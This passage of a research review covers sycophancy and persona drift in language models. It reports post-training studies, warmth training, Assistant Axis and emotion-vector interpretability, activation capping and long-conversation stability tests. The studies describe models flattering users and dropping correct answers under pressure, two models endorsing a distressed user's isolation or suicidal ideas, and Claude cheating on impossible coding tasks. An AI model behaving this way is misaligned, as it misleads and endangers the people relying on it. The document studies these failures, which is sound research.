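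Models changed their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before their first answer. Several abandoned their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was an exception and usually kept answers it had been confident in, so post-training does not have to produce this behaviour.

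### Which stage of training adds it

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and preference training comes later. *Locating Sycophancy* finds that models already give way to objections after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama. In OLMo 2, another open model, the tendency grew at every stage.

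*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, on three kinds of sycophancy before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much larger changes had usually come earlier in training. On the social measures from *ELEPHANT*, Tülu 3's average score rose from 47.5% in the base model to 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training.

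The social score combines several behaviours that appeared at different stages of training. Emotional validation and indirect advice increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while the tendency to accept the user's framing was already strong in the base models. Some of the increase may therefore reflect an assistant's ordinary manner, which is not always a fault. The earlier tendency to accept doubtful premises is more worrying for judgement.

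Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each dataset expressed sycophancy, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. Many of these contained personas, named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

One result from Yang and colleagues appears to contradict *Locating Sycophancy*. On mathematical and medical questions, their base models abandoned correct answers under objection 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. But Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to detailed arguments and citations. A base model that treats claims in its text as evidence could easily change its answer in response to those, but not to a bare "Are you sure?" The claim that post-training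 introduces the habit of giving way therefore seems justified only for objections that offer no argument.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

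People did not choose the winning responses in OLMo 3's preference data, so this doesn't prove that human approval teaches sycophancy. For almost half of the preference pairs, the developers took the winner from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the loser from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, so that OLMo 3 would learn from the difference in quality. GPT-4.1 picked the winners for most of the rest.

An LLM judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the winning responses and 6.4% of the losing ones, so the winners were not visibly more sycophantic either. When tested directly, however, the large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 seems to have picked up this trait from slight differences spread across many thousands of responses. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible barely helped.

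The researchers confirmed the link by training new versions on the Qwen pairs alone. The model gave way 35% of the time when trained with the original winners, but only 0.6% of the time when winners and losers were swapped so that it learned to prefer the small model's responses. The experiment shows that preference training can add sycophancy that no rater asked for. Swapping the pairs is not a remedy, though, because the small model's answers are presumably worse in most other respects.

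This also limits what *Don't Blame The Preferences* can establish. AI graders also chose the preferred responses in Tülu 3's preference data, so at least two of the paper's three models had little or no direct human approval to learn from during preference training. Human taste may still have reached them indirectly because, as Yang and colleagues point out, much of the supervised fine-tuning data was written by AI models that had themselves been through preference training.

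### Training for warmth

Developers often make chatbots warmer on purpose, and they can do so without human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They collected 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes on the rewritten responses.

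The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. General damage from the extra training seems an unlikely explanation, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test.

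Adding a sentence that expressed sadness widened the gap in error rate between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. When the user stated a false belief with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

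In the most useful control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same responses in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So neither the original conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain the warm models' errors.

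It is less clear that a warm tone alone was responsible. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, so models trained on the rewritten responses probably learned to express some approval of the user as well as to sound friendlier. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewrites against the originals, and they acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may also have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

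These models still fail the first test of stable character. When users expressed sadness, the warm models' accuracy fell further below that of the originals, even though the facts in the question had not changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they did not test whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

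Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect when an LLM judge replaced human raters. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that sounded admirable but tended to make such a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one stressing it and one stressing its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

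The researchers then trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric. Models trained on rubrics that stressed the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test responses, compared with 36.9% for the opposing rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The 2.95-point difference between the stressing and opposing rubrics is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended.

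Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect, so whether a kind value produces flattery depends on how the rubric turns it into instructions. Stressing the opposite of a value did not always help, since even the rubric opposing empathy left inappropriate agreement above the neutral level.

### How much of the approval explanation survives

Human approval is still a plausible cause of sycophancy, but not the only one and perhaps not the main one. The ratings usually favour agreement only slightly, and sometimes with good reason, but training can amplify this bias. Models also learn to agree too readily from ordinary text, example responses and other models.

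The studies that followed models through training used open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They did not test what happens when a company trains a large model on its own users' approval. Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral claims is a reason to worry about that case, since people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong may reward a chatbot that tells them so.

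Most of these experiments also used claims with a known answer and exchanges of one or two messages. *Locating Sycophancy* stopped at the user's second message, and the warmth study added one sentence expressing sadness to a factual question. The tests of personal advice come closer to a conversation about Dana, but they graded one reply at a time. None of these experiments measured how earlier replies in a long conversation affect a chatbot's judgement.

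## Measurements inside the model during emotional conversations

Researchers who can download a model's weights can measure how it changes internally during a conversation. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable qualities such as sadness or formality. Projecting the point onto one of these directions gives a single number for how far the activations lie along it at that token.

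Lu and colleagues used this approach to look for the assistant persona and then see what happened to it when users began to confide in the model.

### Finding the assistant persona

The team studied three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so it gave 1,200 responses per role. One question asked what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomat and a cynic should answer that differently.

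An LLM judge filtered out responses in which the model did not play the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining responses. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages differed most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were towards the other. The roles had similar positions along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models.

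The models also answered the questions without a role. Their average activations in this default state fell almost at the consultants' end of the main direction, but nearer the middle of the other directions. So the biggest difference between these models' personas is roughly how much they resemble the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default persona's average activations minus the average activations of all the other roles. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, a default average of (6, 2) and a role average of (1, 2) would give an axis of (5, 0), so only the first number would affect a projection onto the axis. A high projection means the model is close to its default persona, and a low one means it resembles the average of the other roles.

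To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of it while the models were writing, a technique called steering. When asked to play an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model made by Alibaba. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further in that direction produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to go along with harmful roles.

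The researchers also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then more often completed "My job is to" by describing the work of therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to build on helpful human characters that the base model could already imitate, as the persona selection account holds.

### Which conversations moved the models

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, personal troubles and the nature of AI. They invented five users for each domain and gave each user 20 topics, for 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. Three language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users in separate runs of the experiment, in case one of them had unusual conversational habits.

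The models stayed near their default persona in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The drift occurred with all three models and all three simulated users. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial persona drift in some models during much longer agentic coding sessions, where a model works through a task over many steps.

The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning. The lowest projections followed messages that disclosed something emotionally painful, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its experience, or asked for writing in a particular personal voice. Requests for limited tasks or edits, technical questions, and how-to questions kept the models near the default.

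In the example of emotional disclosure, a user tells the chatbot that their hands shook badly in a pottery class. The user does not flatter the chatbot, state a false belief or ask it to play a part. Ordinary confiding was apparently enough to shift the model, which a user would have no reason to expect.

### Accumulation or a fresh reaction

One of the paper's results makes it unlikely that the model drifts in the simplest sense the word suggests, with each message moving it a little further from where it already was.

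Lu and colleagues took 15,000 user messages per model, converted each into a numerical summary of its meaning and tested how well it predicted the position of the next response on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R-squared), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous response.

The user's message predicted the model's position well and the change from its previous position less well. If every sad message pushed the model one step further out, the message should have predicted the change better. The researchers concluded that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before.

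Messages can still have a large effect despite the 10% figure. Suppose a technical question always puts a model at 6 on the axis and a painful disclosure always puts it at 2, whatever came before. A technical question followed by three disclosures gives positions of 6, 2, 2 and 2. Knowing that a message is a disclosure predicts the position perfectly, but it doesn't predict the change, which is −4 after the first disclosure and 0 after the next two. A model that reacted only to the latest message would produce this pattern.

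Yet the average projection in therapy-like conversations fell gradually over the turns. A model that reacts only to the latest message could still produce that curve if the messages became more intimate. They probably did, since a tender reply invites a more personal message, which brings a more tender reply. The change would then build up in the conversation rather than in the model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on what came before it, so their analysis can't separate the two explanations. The 15,000 messages also came from all four domains, and some of their predictive power may come simply from the difference between coding questions and confessions.

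A cleaner test would be to send message 60 from the conversation about Dana as the first message of a new conversation. If the projection is just as low, the model is reacting to the message itself. If it is close to the default, the previous 59 messages lowered the projection in the original conversation.

One of the paper's case studies suggests that history matters somewhat. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. It rose again only after several practical questions about research and investing. Once the projection was back in the normal range, Qwen refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns, whereas earlier it had complied every time. The role therefore still had some influence after the projection looked normal. Qwen only partly met the second test of stable character, which is whether the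 manner recovers when the topic changes.

### Distance from the default and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the default persona, which is not harmful in itself, makes harm more likely. They had the models answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then sent a harmful request, such as one about ransomware. The further a model was from the default in its first answer, the more often it complied with the harmful request. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance.

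The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Responses close to the default were very rarely harmful. But the model moved away from the default because it was told to play a role, so this experiment does not establish that a model drawn away by a grieving user becomes more willing to help with a crime.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection and leaves everything else alone:

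h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the floor. In the two-number example, v is (1, 0). If the floor is 6 and the activations are (2, 3), the projection is 2, which is 4 below the floor. The formula therefore adds 4 along the axis, and the activations become (6, 3), with the second number unchanged. If the activations were (8, 3), the projection would already be above the floor and nothing would change.

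The researchers applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant response, so the cap probably nudges many ordinary responses slightly too.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that try to get a harmful answer by giving the model a bad character to play. It cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Without the cap, these kinds of prompts worked between 65% and 88% of the time, so even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, which may make the method look a little better than it would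 on new prompts.

### A distressed user, with and without the cap

None of those 1,100 prompts came from a user in distress. The evidence on users in distress comes from two simulated conversations that Lu and colleagues describe in detail.

In the first, a user told Llama about a growing attachment to it. Llama initially said its purpose was assistance and conversation. Over the following turns, its projection fell and it began claiming it had never met anyone like this user. Near the end, the user wrote that they didn't want to talk to anyone else, and then that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama missed the emergency and endorsed the idea.

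The second user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised to be there forever and never to ask them to change. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide.

The researchers then replayed both conversations with the cap switched on. Llama still engaged with the user, but it suggested reaching out to other people and treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen still offered comfort and encouraged the user to turn to people they could talk to. Since the user's messages were the same in both versions, it was the cap that made the replies safer, and it did so without making them cold.

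Two conversations can't show how often this would work. A real user would also have answered the capped replies differently, perhaps by opening up to a friend or by getting angry and leaving. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped responses were the best way to handle either situation.

Their models are also well behind the ones most people use. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none reasoned in writing before answering, as many current chatbots do. Companies rarely let outsiders measure the activations of their leading models, so comparable evidence about those models has to come from the companies.

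### Emotion inside Claude

In Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. To get the "emotion vector" for an emotion such as "sad" or "loving", they averaged the activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all the stories.

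The researchers then measured these vectors at the end of a user's message and at the last token before Claude's reply. They used eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in a good reply. One user had just been fired after fifteen years, another was ignoring chest pains, and a third was annoyed by a useless answer. In every case, the "loving" vector rose before Claude began to write. Across all the emotions, the measurements at the two points were only weakly correlated (0.11), so Claude was not simply echoing the user's mood. The measurements just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87).

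Another test changed how much danger a user was in while keeping the user's mood the same. In the test message, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector rose sharply before the reply. A chatbot with sound judgement should have this kind of internal response.

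Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that would stay active for as long as a character felt an emotion. They trained a classifier to detect one, and it did well on the test conversations. But the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so they did not trust it. The emotion vectors are local, meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write.

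An earlier feeling can still affect a later reply. In one pair of messages, the user says their marriage is going well in one and badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector was much higher before Claude's reply when the marriage was going well. This fits the reading of the drift experiment in which the model reacts afresh every time. At message 60 the model may have no stored mood, but the breakup and the bad nights are still in the context window, and it can draw on them again for every reply.

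The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report Anthropic published in April 2026, describes simulated conversations in which two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, expressed more and more distress as a user kept criticising them. They also sometimes mirrored the distress of unhappy users. Later models generally stayed calm and supportive. These findings come from graders who read the text of 30 conversations for each type of user.

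The same document also reports that messages from mildly distressed users produced more activity in vectors related to sadness, and less in those related to joy, than plain factual questions did. Mythos Preview showed this pattern clearly even though its replies to such users are normally calm. A model can evidently represent sadness in response to a sad message without sounding sad in its reply.

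The evidence does not show that Claude feels the emotions these vectors are named after. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, points out that human emotions lack the uniform neural signatures found in Claude. They also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's vectors only alter its output. Sofroniew and colleagues also do not claim that Claude feels anything. The basic arrangement of the vectors does not seem unique to Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar ordering from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but this similarity does not show how those models respond to someone in distress.

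### What happens to judgement when warmth goes up

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the emotion vectors during sycophancy tests to find out whether the vectors influence its judgement. In one test, a user believes their paintings predict disasters and is afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude doubted the predictions, suggested a way to check them and treated the fear as real. When the researchers turned up the "loving" vector, Claude told the user not to fear their gift. When they turned it down, Claude raised much the same doubts as it had without steering, but bluntly.

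Across the test, turning up the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and turning any of them down made it harsher. This resembles what Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found when they trained models to be warm, and it suggests that warmth and agreement are partly connected inside the model. But the "loving" vector came from stories about characters who love someone. Such characters also admire that person and take their side, so turning the vector up may add approval as well as warmth.

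Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the base version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished one on a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people, preferred the chatbot and hoped it would not object. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, but the replies differed. The base model's reply expressed some concern but talked of keeping up a "special connection", while the finished model's reply plainly described cutting off family and friends as a warning sign. The finished model also showed less "elated" activity than the base model and more "weary" and "gloomy" activity.

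Post-training also produced the same shift on neutral prompts, making Claude's playful and enthusiastic emotion vectors less active and its reflective and sad ones more active. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training on approval simply made chatbots more effusive. But the comparison covers all of Anthropic's post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of human ratings, and another company's training may have had quite different effects.

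### Does the axis measure warmth or loss of role?

The same problem affects the Assistant Axis. When a model's projection onto the axis falls during a conversation about a breakup, the model may be losing its assistant role, or it may only be speaking more tenderly. The projection is a single number, and either change could lower it.

Some evidence suggests that a model's distance from its default persona reflects more than warmth. Of the 240 character traits that Lu and colleagues mapped, "supportive" and "patient" were among the closest to Llama's default persona, so a kind reply should not count as a departure from it. In Qwen, a separate direction seems to run from empathetic roles such as counsellor and healer to blunt ones such as hacker and spy, with the default persona somewhere in the middle. But "romantic" was one of the traits furthest from Gemma's default, so a model that speaks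 intimately to a lonely user might well move away from its default. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight line can capture the whole persona. All the directions they found among the roles together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats.

Warmth can vary without a change of role. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that made one character alternate between warm and cool replies by adjusting a single number inside the model. Three raters saw the character's manner change as planned at 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 when the researchers adjusted a randomly chosen number. The warm replies were about as warm as those the model gave without any adjustment, so the method mainly made an eager character cooler.

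The two invented replies at message 60 would make a good test of the axis. Both are warm, but in one the chatbot doubts that Dana's silence proves anything, and in the other it tells the user to cut people off. If the projection is much lower for the second, the axis detects something about judgement. If it is equally low for both, a company using it as an alarm would get a warning about every tender conversation, and a cap might remove some tenderness along with the harm. The emotional-intelligence scores held up under the cap, which is mildly reassuring, although that benchmark has only 171 questions.

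Internal readings can also differ from what people see. In a study reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people chatted with a model beside a display of its internal trait scores. One participant rated the model's empathy +1, the highest possible rating, but its internal empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. In the study, this counted as the participant's mistake. But the replies read as supportive, and the score may have measured something other than what people mean by empathy.

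A chatbot's text can be misleading too. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector during impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated far more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. A calm or kindly tone is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the model. An unusual internal measurement is a good reason to examine the chatbot's replies more closely, but only the replies can show whether its advice has become worse.

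## Tests of whether a model's manner holds over a long conversation

Outsiders can rarely examine the internal workings of a commercial chatbot, but they can score its replies. Several teams have assigned a model a manner, or used its ordinary one, and checked whether it held as the conversation grew. Few of these tests involve a distressed user, and most measure style and identity but not the quality of the advice.

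### Assigned personas that fade

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts. One prompt might be "Always reply in French" and the other a request to show lots of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced one speaker's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then checked how closely the answer still followed the prompt. For the French prompt, it estimated how much of the answer was in French.

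Two copies of Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), each with its own prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. The model gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to behave as the other copy's prompt required, although it had seen only that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues proposed that attention decay was the cause. Attention is the process by which a model weighs earlier text as it produces each new token. The weights add up to 1, so if recent messages gain weight, the system prompt must lose some. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the prompt's share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply. The growing length of the text can't alone explain this pattern, because the share should then also fall during a long reply. In the researchers' mathematical sketch, the other speaker's text pulls the model's representations out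 of the narrow range that the prompt had set.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, as they presented it. The attention measurements came from a different model than the main drift results. Artificially strengthening attention to the prompt gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two other remedies, which lends the hypothesis some support. But many of the test personas were closer to formatting rules than to characters, and a model that stops following an instruction to write in French may still keep its values.

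*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over long dialogues, models with an assigned persona came to behave more like the same models with no persona. The effect was weaker when the conversation kept engaging the persona, as in role-play. Losing the persona could also improve the model's safety and its ability to follow instructions, so this drift isn't always bad for the user.

### Cold advisers that grow warmer

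Some people want a chatbot that gives them the facts without sympathy. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether a chatbot can stay that way. They used a system prompt to create a cold persona that would give useful advice in a distant, procedural, machine-like manner. They also tested a sarcastic persona, which gave sound advice while mocking the user, and a default condition with no added persona.

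The researchers had a language model write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini answered every script in all three conditions, producing 90,000 replies. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 7 for empathic language and for human-likeness, using questions from Godspeed, a questionnaire for rating robots. To calibrate the judge, five people had rated 36 sample replies and written down their reasons.

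| Cold persona | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy relative to default, turns 1–33 | −2.89 | −3.23 | −2.61 |
| Change in empathy over 100 turns | +0.82 | +0.48 | +0.63 |
| Human-likeness relative to default, turns 1–33 | −2.52 | −2.71 | −2.60 |
| Change in human-likeness over 100 turns | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.41 |
| Average distance from default, early | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
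| Average distance from default, late | 1.96 | 2.51 | 2.12 |

All three models became warmer and more human-like despite the prompt. Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in", meaning that a user cannot reliably opt out of the company's preferred warmth. The term overstates the effect, because users who asked for a cold adviser mostly still had one. Late in the conversations, the cold persona was still 72% to 85% as far from the default as it had been early on.

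The empathy result is the more reliable of the two. On replies held back for checking, the judge's empathy scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the human average. Its human-likeness scores had a correlation of only 0.54 and were off by 2 points on average. The human raters also agreed with each other much less about human-likeness than about empathy.

The cold persona moved towards the default about twice as far in mental health conversations as in entertainment ones. Reani and colleagues suggest that the pull towards warmth is strongest where companies see the most risk. The cold persona may also have started further from the default in mental health conversations, since a model's ordinary replies to someone with a mental health problem are presumably warmer.

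Sarcasm faded much faster in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which lost more than half of their distance from the default manner, while Gemini lost almost none. Holding firmly to an assigned manner is not good in itself, since Gemini was also the only one of the three to adopt a deliberately harmful persona, which it did in all 100 trials of a separate test.

The scripts were fixed, so the test could not show how a slightly kinder reply might lead a real user to write a more personal message. The test also used a sliding context window, which drops older text as a conversation grows, so by the end a model may no longer have had its own early, colder replies to imitate.

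### Personal opinions after hours of coding

*ContextEcho* tests the ordinary assistant instead of an assigned persona. The researchers collected 57 long working sessions, mostly programming, in which people used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex CLI. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a question unrelated to the work, and then discarded the copy, so the questions never affected the original session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but choose Python and praise the instant feedback after a long session.

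An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). To separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length, the researchers also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. For example, scores of 2.8 after filler and 2.0 after the real session give a gap of 0.8.

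The team tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user turns. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, and Claude Opus 4.1's was near zero. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5's gap reached 1.20, while GPT-6 showed almost no drift. Neither the company nor the use of written reasoning predicted which models drifted.

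The size of the effect depends heavily on who grades it. Five judges scored the larger collection of sessions and disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive or negative. They agreed much better on which models drifted more than others. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which require no judge, also differed between the two kinds of answer. So the models' writing did change, but a figure such as 0.83 means little outside the marking scheme that produced it.

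The drift was usually present at the earliest checkpoint, a tenth of the way into a session, and declined slightly afterwards. Unrelated sessions, and real ones with their contents shuffled, caused shifts of similar size. The models seem to have reacted more to the presence of real work than to a particular shared history. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern inside models, whose position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message.

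That may also explain why compaction made so little difference, since a summary of real work is still about real work. When a session outgrows the context window, the software replaces much of the earlier text with a summary. Across 169 such events, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03, well within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect. A user who wants to correct drift in a long chat would do better to open a new one than to wait for compaction.

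All 23 models read a transcript in which Claude had written the assistant's side. Some of the drift may therefore come from imitating Claude's voice, much as Llama 2 picked up the habits of its conversation partner. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code caused roughly twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, which fits that explanation. The researchers did not test whether each model drifts as much after a long session of its own.

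### What a short reminder can do

*ContextEcho* tried to reverse the drift with a reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once before the question. The reminder was two user messages, each followed by a scripted acknowledgement. One message told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no relational opinions about the user. The other demonstrated a one-line answer to a programming request. Scores then rose almost to the maximum for nearly all the models.

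A model that has just been reminded that it has no preferences can easily pass a test of whether it claims any. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. On other tasks with strict output formats, it helped no more than a similarly structured exchange that did not mention the persona. It probably works as a general cue to answer briefly and formally. That might be useful in programming, but telling a model that it has no relational opinions about the user could make its next reply to a grieving person rather curt.

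Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders more thoroughly. They had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and measured how far the visible symptoms faded. Repeating the whole persona description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Sending reminders only after the model had drifted worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

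These results suggest that attention decay doesn't fully explain the drift, because most of it remained even when the description was repeated right next to the reply. Each reminder was present for only one reply, which may have limited its effect, but a third kind of message, delivered just as briefly, reduced drift by 87%. To produce this message, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote specific instructions, such as to show more distractibility. The comparison used the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to score the result, so the 87% probably overstates the effect. It still suggests that a model responds better to a description of what has changed than to a general request to stay in character.

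### What happens when two models talk

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics with each other for 20 turns, which removed the influence a human user has with each message. They converted each reply into a numerical summary of its text and tracked how these summaries changed.

When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies began in much the same region as every other model's and then moved to a region specific to that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because the conversations kept ending up there across topics and repeated runs. Replacing the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones gave the same broad pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented unusually often on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 argued and disagreed more than the others.

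When different models talked to each other, they influenced each other unequally. On a scale from 0 (the model's own usual end point) to 1 (its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models paired with Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation more, and those paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Every model also moved a good distance in directions that led towards neither end point, so the result was not a simple blend of the two styles.

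Models that changed their style did not reliably change their opinions. When they were not assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support for the topics but did not move to extremes. In the mixed debates, some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept its position even as its wording grew closer to its partner's. A chatbot could likewise adopt a user's way of speaking without accepting the user's conclusions, but a debate between two models is weak evidence about a conversation with someone in distress.

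Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used. If so, a small bias towards warmth is enough to produce an extreme result when neither copy counteracts it.

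### What each study takes as its starting point

The cold persona moved towards the default assistant, while the models in *ContextEcho* and in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations moved away from that default. These findings seem to conflict only if "drift" means the same change in each study.

| Study | Starting point | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An assigned persona | Away from it and towards the other speaker's |
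| *Persistent Personas?* | An assigned persona | Towards the model's behaviour without one |
| Reani and colleagues | A cold or sarcastic persona | Towards the model's default |
| *ContextEcho* | The default assistant | Towards more personal, opinionated replies |
| Lu and colleagues | The default assistant | Away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations |

Two influences would be enough to produce all of these results. Training pulls a model towards its default manner, and the text of the conversation pulls it towards whatever fits that text. A model that starts far from its default can therefore drift a long way back towards it, whereas any drift in a model that starts at its default must be away from it.

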